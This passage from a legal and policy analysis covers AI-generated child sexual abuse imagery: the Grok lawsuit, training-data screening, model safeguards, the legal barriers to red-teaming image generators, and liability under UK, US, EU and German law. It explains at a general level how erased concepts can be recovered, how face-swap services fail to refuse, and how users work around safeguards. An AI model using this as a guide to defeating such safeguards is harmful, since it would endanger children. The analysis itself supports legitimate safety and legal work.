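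Grok's terms of service treat posts on X, the social network connected to it, as training material. The plaintiff therefore argues that the model probably took in abuse images posted there, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. She also alleges that xAI trained Grok on its own output, which Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes as a potential cycle.

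Doe could prove that Grok produced pictures of her without proving that xAI trained it on images of her abuse. A user might have uploaded an old photograph and asked Grok to alter it, and the complaint alleges that xAI designed Grok to alter photographs of real people. CyberScoop also reports an allegation that known hash values for her images have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. Such a match would suggest that the picture was a copy or light edit of an original, because a newly composed scene would not normally match. The terms of service show that xAI could use posts for training, but not that it used these posts or failed to filter them out. xAI's training records would be much better evidence, and Doe could ask the court to order their release to her.

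If Doe is recognisable in the generated pictures, she may not need the argument about training, because she would have the same kind of claim as the girls in Boland, who sued under the same federal law. The allegation about training matters more for other members of the proposed class, which could include thousands of people, if Grok was trained on images of their abuse but never produced a recognisable picture of them.

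The company did not respond to AFP or CyberScoop about the suit. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a statement the company issued in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued over sexual images made with Grok. The company said that "protecting children is non-negotiable", that users had deliberately worked around its safeguards, and that it had tightened them. It was responding to the states' claims, not Doe's. As of early December 2026, her claims remained allegations, and a judge had yet to decide whether the proposed class could sue together. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm in a separate suit mainly about altered family photographs, says that Stability AI's open-weight models were also allegedly trained on CSAM.

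Doe has asked the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Such an order could apply to Grok only if a model can legally count as illegal material.

### Whether a model could count as an image

The federal definition of a visual depiction includes data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Guidance in England has a similar rule. As Mai and colleagues point out, a compressed file or a link leads back to one particular image, but a model's weights do not store images in that way. A court would have to decide what "conversion" means when applied to weights.

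On a narrow reading, a model would count only if someone could recover a particular abuse photograph from it. Some researchers treat training as compression, which suggests that weights encode some of the training data. But Mai and colleagues note that those studies concern language models and that compression does not imply that anyone can recover a specific item. Memorisation is better evidence, because it sometimes allows a near copy. In debates about privacy and copyright, policymakers have tended to regard recovery as plausible only if it is easy. If courts took the same approach, a model that reproduced an abuse photograph in response to a simple request might qualify, but one that did so only after a specialist's long search probably would not. Even then, the possession offence requires knowledge, which most people who download a model do not have.

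A wider reading would cover any model that can produce an abuse image, whether or not it was trained on one. This would make many general-purpose generators contraband because of images that nobody has prompted them to produce. It also fits American law badly, because a jury cannot decide whether an image is obscene, or whether a real child is recognisable in it, until the image exists.

The wider reading has more support in the English statute, which covers data that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph as well as a photograph, so the child need not exist. But in 2026 Parliament created a separate offence for image generators made with the intention of creating CSAM. It would have had much less reason to do so if every model capable of producing CSAM already counted as an indecent image.

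Pfefferkorn argues that add-on files are not image files and that current federal law does not cover models trained on abuse photographs. She suggests a narrow new offence of knowingly trafficking in such models, similar to existing laws on eavesdropping devices. This seems better than stretching the definition of an image, because legislators could specify what a defendant must have known and which models the offence covers.

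### Records and screening

Whichever view a country takes, a developer has to keep photographs of real abuse out of its training data, because possessing them is itself a crime. The Stanford Internet Observatory recommends checking new datasets against lists of known abuse images, either with a tool such as PhotoDNA or in partnership with a child-protection organisation. This is best done before training. A popular open dataset is hard to clean afterwards, because its images are scattered across the web and nobody controls every copy of the dataset's list of them.

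Screening misses some abuse images and removes some innocent ones, because hash lists contain only known images and the classifiers that look for new ones make errors. Amazon's loose threshold is sensible for deciding what to delete, since losing some innocent pictures does little harm to a large dataset, but it is less suitable for deciding what to report to people looking for victims.

Good records would also have made Amazon's finds more useful. NCMEC told Bloomberg that the company gave almost no information about where the images came from, which left investigators with nothing to act on. Amazon replied that it did not have this information because of how it obtained the data, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes it as saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024. A developer could avoid the problem by recording each image's original link, supplier,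 collection date and hash. It should also record which lists it checked, how close a match it required and what it removed. It doesn't need to keep the abuse images to keep these records.

Such records matter most under the American view that only harm to a real child removes protection. If courts accept the argument about training data, the records could help to support the federal defence that nobody used "any actual minor" to produce a picture. They would have to cover the base model and every later round of fine-tuning, so a developer who builds on someone else's open-weight model also depends on that person's records. A clean scan shows only that nothing in the data matched the lists at that time, so it is worth repeating as the lists grow.

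Where the law protects recognisable children, scanning for abuse images is not enough, because a model can also learn a child's face from holiday photographs that are not on any hash list. A developer who fine-tunes a model on pictures of particular people should know who they are, how old they were and where the pictures came from. Nobody can realistically check this for every face in a dataset of billions of images, so a more practical precaution is to avoid training the same model on both pornography and pictures of children. This also reduces the risk that the model will combine the two.

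In England, a realistic picture has the same legal status whatever images the model was trained on, so a developer that can prove it collected no illegal photographs to build its model could still have a model that produces illegal images. The training images matter more under the current EU directive, because its optional exemption for private use depends partly on the source material. A person who downloaded a model might need its training records to know whether they qualified for the exemption.

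## Safeguards in the model and the legal limits on testing them

Developers can keep abuse photographs out of an image generator's training data, change the finished model, and check what users send and receive. None of these safeguards can determine whether a picture is obscene, and most cannot determine whether the child in it is real. A developer therefore usually has to block all sexual images of children, including some that American law may protect.

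The safeguards work differently on the two kinds of image because the user usually uploads the child's photograph to make a morphed image, while the model invents the child in a fully synthetic one.

| Safeguard | Effect on fully synthetic images | Effect on morphed images |
|---|---|---|
| Removing CSAM from the training data | Limits what the model learns about abuse, but it may combine other things it has learned | Little effect on edits of ordinary photographs |
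| Not training one model on both children and adult sexual content | Useful if the developer removes nearly all of one or the other | Useful mainly if the developer removes the adult content |
| Removing a concept from a trained model | Partial | Partial |
| Checking requests and finished images | Can block them | Can block them |
| Checking uploaded photographs | Little, unless the user starts from a picture | Can block them |
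| Restricting edits of real people | None | Can block them |

### What each safeguard can stop

Removing CSAM before training prevents the model from copying a known abuse photograph or learning a victim's face from it. It is less clear whether this also stops the model from producing new abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as an open question whether removing 99.9% of the abuse images would be enough. Researchers cannot study this directly, because they would need illegal images to train the model and might produce more when they tested it. Imperfect removal may still be worth doing, since a model seems to need a minimum number of examples before it can combine two concepts.

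Images of children and adult sexual content should be kept out of the same training set because a model can combine subjects it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities, some with blonde hair and others wearing glasses, but none with both. Given enough examples of each, the models produced blonde people in glasses. The developer therefore has to remove one of the two subjects from the training data, even if they never appear in the same picture.

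Removing most pictures of children from the training data may not be enough either. Cretu and colleagues (2025), cited by Kale and colleagues, removed 94% of them and used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Their models could still produce a child wearing glasses. In a very large dataset, the remaining 6% can be many pictures, so the result does not show that complete removal would fail. Glasses are also a small addition to a face, and nudity may be harder or easier for a model to combine with a child's body.

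For most general-purpose products, removing adult sexual material is better than removing pictures of children. Users have many innocent reasons to want pictures of children, and removing those pictures would do little to prevent edits of a photograph the user supplies. However, filters for sexual content make mistakes, and children's medical images are especially hard to sort.

If a developer finds a problem after training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the offending pictures, but that may be too expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a concept, and they need only a written description of the concept. According to Kale and colleagues, these methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and determined users can sometimes recover the concept. Mai and colleagues cite research in which models that seemed to have lost a concept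 could still produce it when editing pictures, so developers need to test editing separately from generation. Erasing a concept also does not undo the training, so it would not help much if a court cared whether the model was trained on abuse photographs.

Companies that host their own models can also use classifiers to check requests, uploaded photographs and finished images. Checking the finished image is the most general of these safeguards, because it does not depend on what the user typed or where the child's face came from. Checking uploads is mainly useful against morphed images. A service can compare each upload with hashes of known abuse images and refuse to make sexual edits to any photograph of a person.

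It is hard to know how well these classifiers work. Most developers cannot lawfully collect CSAM to train them on, and no public benchmark exists. Developers can use requests that their testers invent, but Kale and colleagues warn that these may not resemble what offenders type.

There is better evidence about restrictions on editing. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image. Mai and colleagues report that 70% of the services complied and 30% refused because of some kind of safeguard. The audit covered specialised face-swap services, so it is weak evidence about large companies' general-purpose generators. But it shows that many services had not adopted even a simple restriction, such as refusing to undress anybody, which doesn't require estimating whether the person in the photograph is seventeen or eighteen.

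Researchers are also trying to protect photographs before anyone uploads them, by adding changes too small to see that are meant to make editing software fail. The Australian Federal Police and Monash University have worked on one version. Some research suggests that the protection does not survive ordinary processing of the picture. It also does not protect photographs already online.

People can modify an open-weight model after downloading it, so its developer depends mostly on what was left out during training. A company that hosts its model can also keep checking requests and outputs, and fix faults as it finds them. This difference matters because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models, according to Kale and colleagues. Some researchers are developing models that lose their abilities if someone fine-tunes them for a harmful purpose, but these methods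 often require the developer to train on the task it wants to prevent, which the law does not allow for CSAM.

### Testing under American law

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce what it should refuse. Testers can ask for most kinds of harmful content directly, but if a tester asks for a sexual image of a child and the model produces one, the tester may have committed a crime. Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in American law. The legal risk depends on the kind of image produced.

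Morphed images carry the greatest legal risk. The federal provision does not require obscenity, and Congress barred the defence that nobody used an actual minor. A good purpose may not help. Dean Boland altered photographs to show courts what software could do, a purpose similar to a red team's, and the girls in them still won damages. A company can reduce this risk by never uploading a real child's photograph or naming a real child in a request, but the model may still produce a recognisable face by chance.

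A realistic image in which no real child is recognisable falls under paragraph (B), which covers images "indistinguishable from" a minor. If the image is not obscene, the 2002 decision in Free Speech Coalition probably protects it. A company could log every test to support the defence that it used no actual minor, but the prosecution might argue that the photographs in the training data count as using actual minors.

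Many of the images a red team most needs to know about would be obscene, so producing them could be an offence under section 1466A. The section's defence for someone with fewer than three images is of little use to a team that needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often a safeguard fails. An argument that the images have serious scientific value, and are therefore not obscene, would be weak because the Miller test concerns the value of the work itself, and here the value is in the test results.

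Anderegg offers little protection to a company testing a model. The ruling covers only people who keep such images at home, not a company that stores them on its servers. Testers also produce the images, and the production charge against Anderegg survived. The government conceded in his case that the images depict no actual child, but a company could not count on the same concession. Testers may also need to send results to colleagues or contractors, and Stanley has never protected distribution. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

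Prosecutors might well decline to charge a company that tested its model responsibly, but the company would be relying on their discretion. Kale and colleagues conclude that, of the groups they consider, only law enforcement may lawfully generate CSAM. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC may hold existing material but may not generate more to assess a model. Police forces might lack the money or technical expertise to do the testing.

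### Indirect tests and their limits

According to Kale and colleagues, developers say they either test with substitutes, usually called proxies, or avoid such tests entirely. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes one proxy, suggested by Thorn, that tests separately whether a model can depict a child and whether it can depict a nude adult. If it can do both, it is assumed to be able to combine them. Both tests can be lawful, and the assumption is cautious. But many general-purpose models would fail, and the result would not show whether the request filters and output checks work.

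A developer can test those filters without creating any images by sending forbidden requests to the classifier while the generator is switched off. This measures how often the classifier blocks a request, but not what the generator would have produced from the requests that got through. For editing tools, testers can use photographs of consenting adults to check whether a service will undress people at all. If the service allows such edits for adults, the test does not show whether it would recognise a child.

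Another approach is to inspect a model without producing any images. Mai and colleagues describe a method for detecting add-on files specialised for CSAM. Researchers feed random noise through the model, record its internal activity and use the pattern to classify the add-on. This could help a hosting site check many uploads without staff having to see the material. It is less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who needs to know whether that model can also produce abuse images.

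All these tests depend on how closely the proxy resembles real abuse imagery. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the two differently, and that offenders may customise models in ways the tests do not cover. A good score could therefore result from an easy proxy rather than an effective safeguard. To check, someone with legal authority would have to run the same procedure on real material and compare the results. If the results agreed closely, other developers could rely on the proxy with more confidence.

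Even a careful indirect test can produce an illegal image by accident. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, advises companies to decide in advance how they will respond to such an image and report it. The alliance's template for CyberTipline reports explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The template is a useful precaution after the confusion over Amazon's reports in 2025.

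Published test results need similar care. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million. A company may also report more failures than before because it is testing more thoroughly. If the public treats every failure as evidence of a dangerous product, companies have a reason to test less or to publish nothing.

Few companies publicly discuss how they test their models for child sexual exploitation material. Mithani reports that several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn, which include red teaming. Anthropic told her that its own experts test for such material. Without more detail, it is difficult to judge how much testing the law prevents and how much companies would have skipped anyway.

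### The case for a federal safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law that lets companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. She argues that the public benefits if the major companies can find faults in their models before offenders do, because tens of millions of people use those models every day.

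The uncertainty also affects organisations dedicated to child protection. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn's engineers also have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to view CSAM, which slows work on its detection tools.

Weaker alternatives to legislation include an executive order or a public letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute responsible testers. In 2022 the department adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. But a later administration can withdraw either the letter or the order, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also negotiate its own agreement with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks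 this would not work on a large scale.

One objection is that offenders might pose as researchers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people employed by or under contract to a particular company. This would exclude someone who claims after his arrest that he was testing a model at home. It would also exclude independent researchers, who may be more willing than the company to publish bad results. Congress could include them by licensing approved institutions. Kale and colleagues recommend secure testing by vetted institutions.

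A safe harbour also does not make unwilling companies test their models. In an opinion article after the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings and said that xAI could be doing more to make its models safer, according to Newser. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Such reluctance is a reason to add a duty to test, but companies that are willing to test still need legal protection.

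Some states have already created exceptions. Mithani cites Arkansas, whose law on possessing CSAM exempts adversarial testing. But a state can make exceptions only to its own offences, so a test that Arkansas permits could still lead to a federal charge. The exemption also offers no protection in other states where a company keeps its servers or employs testers.

Two bills in Congress address related problems. Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes a proposal by Senators Cornyn and Kim about training data. The other bill, described in BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), had passed one chamber by May 2026. It would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for police or prosecutors. To qualify, a company would need a contract with a public agency and would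 have to meet specific security requirements. The bill does not cover red teaming, but Congress could set similar conditions for testers.

### The British testing defence

British developers faced an even simpler legal obstacle, because English law bans realistic sexual images of invented children as well as real ones. Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows the government to make regulations that "provide defences to relevant offences for persons who are authorised" to test technology. An authorised tester could investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool can be used to create it.

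The offences listed in section 112 include making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and possessing prohibited images such as drawings. The defence can therefore cover morphed and fully synthetic images, whether or not they look realistic. The list also includes the new offence concerning CSAM image generators, so regulations could protect a tester who has to possess such a tool to examine it. It also covers offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, and the corresponding offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

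The Act does not say which organisations may apply. When the UK government announced the measure, it named AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says it expects the number of organisations to be small. The institute and the Home Office are consulting on conditions to prevent leaks, limit testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. The regulations may allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees and punish breaches of the conditions with a fine.

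Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the government the power to create the defence. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence was not yet operational. Until the government makes the regulations and authorises somebody, a British developer who deliberately generates such an image has no defence under this section.

Authorisation in Britain would not protect a company from prosecution in the United States. An American developer could have its model tested in London, but sending the resulting images to engineers in California would be a serious risk. It would be safer for the British testers to send back only failure rates and descriptions of the faults. The engineers would then know that a safeguard had failed, though the cause might be harder to find.

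### Voluntary guidance and compulsory testing

AISI and Thorn published a safety protocol on 17 December 2025. According to Thorn (2025), it covers the whole life of an AI system, from training to the hosting and moderation of content. It advises developers on reducing the risk that people will prompt or adapt their models to produce CSAM. For hosting platforms, it suggests monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, such as how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model output.

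The protocol complements the testing defence because a test only reveals a fault, and someone must still decide what to do about it. AISI also accepts that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. But the protocol is guidance, so companies can ignore it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of Parliament asked the government in January 2026 about making the protocol mandatory for all AI developers.

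In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the testing defence but notes that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants Parliament to pass an AI bill requiring developers to test systems before release to ensure that nobody can adapt them to generate CSAM. Developers would also have to build in protections and screen their training data against lists of known abuse images. The charity cites a survey of 2,204 British adults in which more than four in five wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design. This shows broad support for the principle, but the charity does not report any question about the costs.

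The case for compulsory testing of hosted generators is strong, because the companies least likely to test voluntarily may have the weakest safeguards, and a company can fix a hosted model when a test reveals a fault. The proposed standard is much harder to apply to open-weight models. No test before release can show that nobody will adapt a model to produce abuse images, so a strict reading of the standard could prevent developers from releasing most open-weight image generators. A more workable rule would require developers to test for foreseeable misuse, including by fine-tuning, and to correct the faults they reasonably can.

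The government has resisted compulsory testing of advanced AI more generally. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in December that British legislation on its own could restrict access to technology developed overseas. Even a narrower requirement, limited to CSAM, might lead a foreign developer to withhold a model from Britain rather than submit it for testing. The government would also have to finish the regulations under section 111 first, because the direct tests it would require are still a crime.

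## When the maker or host of a generator is liable

A developer that learns from testing that its generator can produce abuse images is not necessarily liable for the ones its users make. The user who requests the image is the obvious offender. Several legislatures have also banned the tool itself, usually depending on the purpose it was made for. In American civil courts, plaintiffs focus more on what the company could have prevented, and their claims nearly always require that a real child appear in the image.

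### The British offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The section makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or facilitating their creation. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a model file, an add-on or a website.

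CSA images include indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs, and prohibited images such as drawings. It therefore makes no difference whether the tool produces realistic pictures or cartoons, or whether the children in them exist. Oddly, possessing a generator of prohibited cartoons carries a higher maximum prison sentence (five years) than possessing the cartoons themselves (three years).

The government wanted to close a gap in the law that left possession of these models legal. According to its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models on abuse photographs or on one child's likeness and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

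According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of section 46A mostly supports this, because a company that builds a general-purpose generator does not make it for creating abuse images, even if it knows a few customers will try. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and section 46A contains no test for deciding what a thing is for. A company that noticed customers were paying for abuse images, and adjusted its model to please them, would closely resemble the offenders the government has in mind.

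Parliament was more precise in section 66I, a companion offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that covers generators of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing to create such images. Unlike section 46A, section 66I also gives a defence to defendants who prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using it without the consent of the person shown.

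Its defences are narrower. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they prove that another person sent them the generator unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person who made or adapted the generator cannot use either defence. Other defences protect the intelligence services, the regulator Ofcom and people who investigate crime. The planned testing defence would add authorised testers.

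A website that stores files for its users commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a CSA image generator when the user supplied it, and if it removed the file promptly after finding out. This protects a site that unknowingly hosts a user's add-on, but not a company that offers its own generator.

If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Carelessness by the officer is not enough. The offence also applies to British nationals and British companies that act abroad.

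The official text of the Act still listed section 46A as not yet in force in late July 2026. The companion offence on intimate images came into force on 29 June, so for at least several weeks the new law let British prosecutors charge the maker of a nudification tool but not the maker of a CSAM generator.

### Sole intent, design and function

American states use different tests for liability. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a civil statute, forbids people to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Tennessee makes it a crime to deal in technology designed for that purpose. Wyoming similarly makes it a crime to develop such a system, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

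Sole intent is the easiest of these tests to escape, because a defendant only needs a believable second purpose. A design test is harder to avoid, since a prosecutor can point to the training images, sample pictures and advertising. Texas also has a criminal offence that avoids the problem. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, it is a felony there to use a child's image with the intent to train an AI model to produce CSAM. The prosecutor has to prove that intent, but not that the model has no other use.

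Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, liability depends on what a service does, not on its maker's purpose. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users "nudify" a picture, which means producing a realistic image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show. The law protects adults as well as children. It exempts software that requires the user to apply substantial technical skill and judgment in shaping the output. Professional photo-editing software would probably be exempt, but a service with an "undress" button would not.

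The table applies the four tests to three kinds of product. The answers for Texas concern only its sole-intent rule.

| Law | General-purpose image generator | Add-on fine-tuned to produce CSAM | Nudification service that accepts photographs of anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 46A | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered only if somebody made or adapted it for images of children; section 66I is the easier charge |
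| Texas | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered, if it has a real use with consenting adults |
| Tennessee | Not covered | Covered | Depends on evidence that somebody designed it for images of children |
| Minnesota | Covered if users can undress a real person without technical skill | Covered if it does this to a real child, but not if it invents the child | Covered |

The first three laws are easy to apply to the specialised add-on but harder to apply to the nudification service, whose owner can say that he meant it for pictures of adults. Minnesota's law covers the service whatever its owner intended, but it does not cover fully synthetic images because it requires an original picture of an identifiable person.

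It is also the only one of the four that seriously threatens a large company with a general-purpose product. The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and a person shown in a nudified picture can sue for up to three times their actual damages. The statute has no defence for a company that takes reasonable precautions. A court might read one into the word "allow", since a company arguably does not allow what it tries hard to prevent. If courts don't, a company whose generator blocks nearly every such request could still face very large penalties for the few that get through.

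xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to stop Minnesota's anti-nudification law, arguing that it restricts free speech. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that the US Justice Department supported the lawsuit. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), he said that xAI had waited too long, since it had sued just before the law took effect on August 1. He did not decide the free-speech question, but he called the constitutional issues "complex" and promised to consider them fully, as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*.

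The company appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The same court upheld Jeffrey Anderson's conviction under strict scrutiny. That test may be harder for Minnesota's law to pass, because the law covers adults and restricts a tool rather than a single harmful picture.

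### Aiding a user's crime in Germany

A country may not need a special law about tools if its ordinary criminal law already covers people who help an offender. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for Germany. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed a basic scenario, changing its features one by one. The two pairs worked separately, then discussed and settled their differences.

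In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately generates realistic CSAM. The provider developed the model with state-of-the-art safeguards but cannot see or control what the user does after the download. The user is the main offender. The provider may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if it acted intentionally, because German law does not punish negligence for these offences. German criminal law also applies only to individuals, so the defendant on the provider's side would be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative.

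Intent is a lower bar here than it sounds. A provider does not have to want anyone to make abuse images. It may be enough that the provider recognised the risk and accepted it. Most of the features that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues varied matter because they affect what a court could infer about the provider's state of mind:

- Good safeguards suggest that the provider did not accept the risk, while absent or outdated ones suggest that it did.
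- If the provider advertises nudity as a purpose of the model, this helps to prove intent, and if it advertises CSAM, intent is clear.
- A provider that hosts its model may learn what users are making, and must then act on that knowledge.
- If a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that person, because the original developer is further removed from the user's crime.

The safeguards have to be state of the art when the user gains access. Users of a hosted model gain access anew with each request, while users of a downloadable model gain access when they download it, not when it is published. A researcher who released a well-protected model in 2024 could therefore face questions about a 2026 download if better safeguards existed by then. For this reason, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn researchers about permanent archives, where nobody can update or withdraw a model.

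Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the provider either. They may even help the prosecution, because they show that the provider foresaw the problem. This part of the analysis is less convincing, because nearly every provider of an image generator now knows of the risk, whether or not its terms forbid CSAM. An unenforced ban is poor evidence of good faith, but it should not count against the provider.

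Offering a model that produces only drawings can still carry legal risk in Germany. Users there may lawfully keep the drawings, but distributing them to the public is a crime, and the provider usually cannot tell which users will do so. A provider that hosts the model abroad can still come under German law if its user is in Germany, because German law treats aiding as taking place both where the helper acts and where the main offence happens. For CSAM, German prosecutors can also pursue an offence that took place entirely abroad and involved no Germans.

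A company can add to its liability by how it handles images after they are generated. Storing a user's images is not a crime until the company actually knows about them, and it must then remove or block them without delay. If it knowingly sells user histories that contain CSAM, prosecutors could charge the person responsible as a main offender for distributing it.

All of this is four lawyers' reading, and other German lawyers may disagree. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against a provider of a generative model. But they point out that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but German providers got clear statutory rules only in 2007.

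### The European Union's ban

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate CSAM. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July, added the ban, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system. A company that violates the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

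The EU's CSAM prohibition takes its definition from Directive 2011/93, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist. It therefore covers generators of both morphed and fully synthetic images, but probably not a system that draws only obvious cartoons. Unlike the CSAM prohibition, a separate new prohibition on realistic intimate images made without consent applies only if the person shown is identifiable.

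The EU ban seems to work in practice as a duty to take precautions, although the words "an AI system that generates" CSAM might literally describe any model that has ever produced one such image. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, confirms that the ban extends beyond systems designed to generate CSAM. It adds that the CSAM ban is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, which could matter to police and authorised testers.

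The details of the ban are still unsettled, and the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect.

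The ban may also influence criminal cases. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argued that a provider's failure to comply with the AI Act could help show that it accepted the risk of abuse. The ban came after their paper and strengthens their argument, because a provider without adequate safeguards now breaks a rule written specifically to prevent CSAM.

### Who can sue in the United States

American civil law lets people harmed by these crimes sue. The girls in *Doe v. Boland* sued under 18 U.S.C. § 2255, often called Masha's Law, which covers a list of federal sex crimes against minors. A plaintiff can claim actual losses instead of the fixed $150,000 that each girl won, and can also recover legal fees and seek punitive damages. Section 2252A(f) separately lets "any person aggrieved" by a CSAM offence seek damages and an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. An injunction may matter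 more than money to a plaintiff who wants a company to change its generator.

These statutes fit a girl in a morphed image well, because the image begins with her photograph, her classmates may recognise her, and she can describe what has happened to her since. A fully synthetic image usually depicts no real child, so nobody can truthfully tell a court that she is the child in it, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have themselves been injured.

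In most cases, only prosecutors and regulators can act against the maker of a generator over fully synthetic images, but there are possible exceptions. Section 2252A(f), unlike section 2255, also covers violations of the obscenity offence in section 1466A, which does not require a real child. If a stranger sent a boy obscene generated images, the boy might count as "aggrieved" and be able to sue, even though the images show no real person. The survivor who sued xAI in August 2026 relies partly on her claim that it trained Grok on images of her abuse.

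Even a plaintiff who is recognisable in an image has to connect the company to the crime. The federal CSAM offences require a defendant to act knowingly, and a company whose software answers millions of requests may know nothing about a particular picture. Plaintiffs can still argue that the company knew what kind of pictures people were making. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that such general awareness can be enough in Germany if the provider accepted the risk, but American courts have not decided whether it is enough under the federal statutes.

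State law offers claims that do not depend on a federal crime. In a product-liability claim for defective design, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous and, in many states, that the company could have built a safer one. Competitors' products can help show that a safer design was possible. Chatbots from Google and OpenAI refused the request "put her in a bikini" when NPR tested it in 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). A company can still argue that software is not legally a product, or that the user's crime caused the harm.

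These claims are easier to make against a service built to undress people, because its operator can hardly argue that users employed it in an unexpected way. A lawsuit filed in New Jersey in October 2025 concerns ClothOff, an app that allegedly let paying users choose from a menu of pornographic poses. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the plaintiff, who was sixteen, alleges that classmates used the app on pictures from her Instagram account that showed her at fourteen.

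### Section 230 and a company's own output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), the main federal protection for internet companies, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user uploads a defamatory post, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

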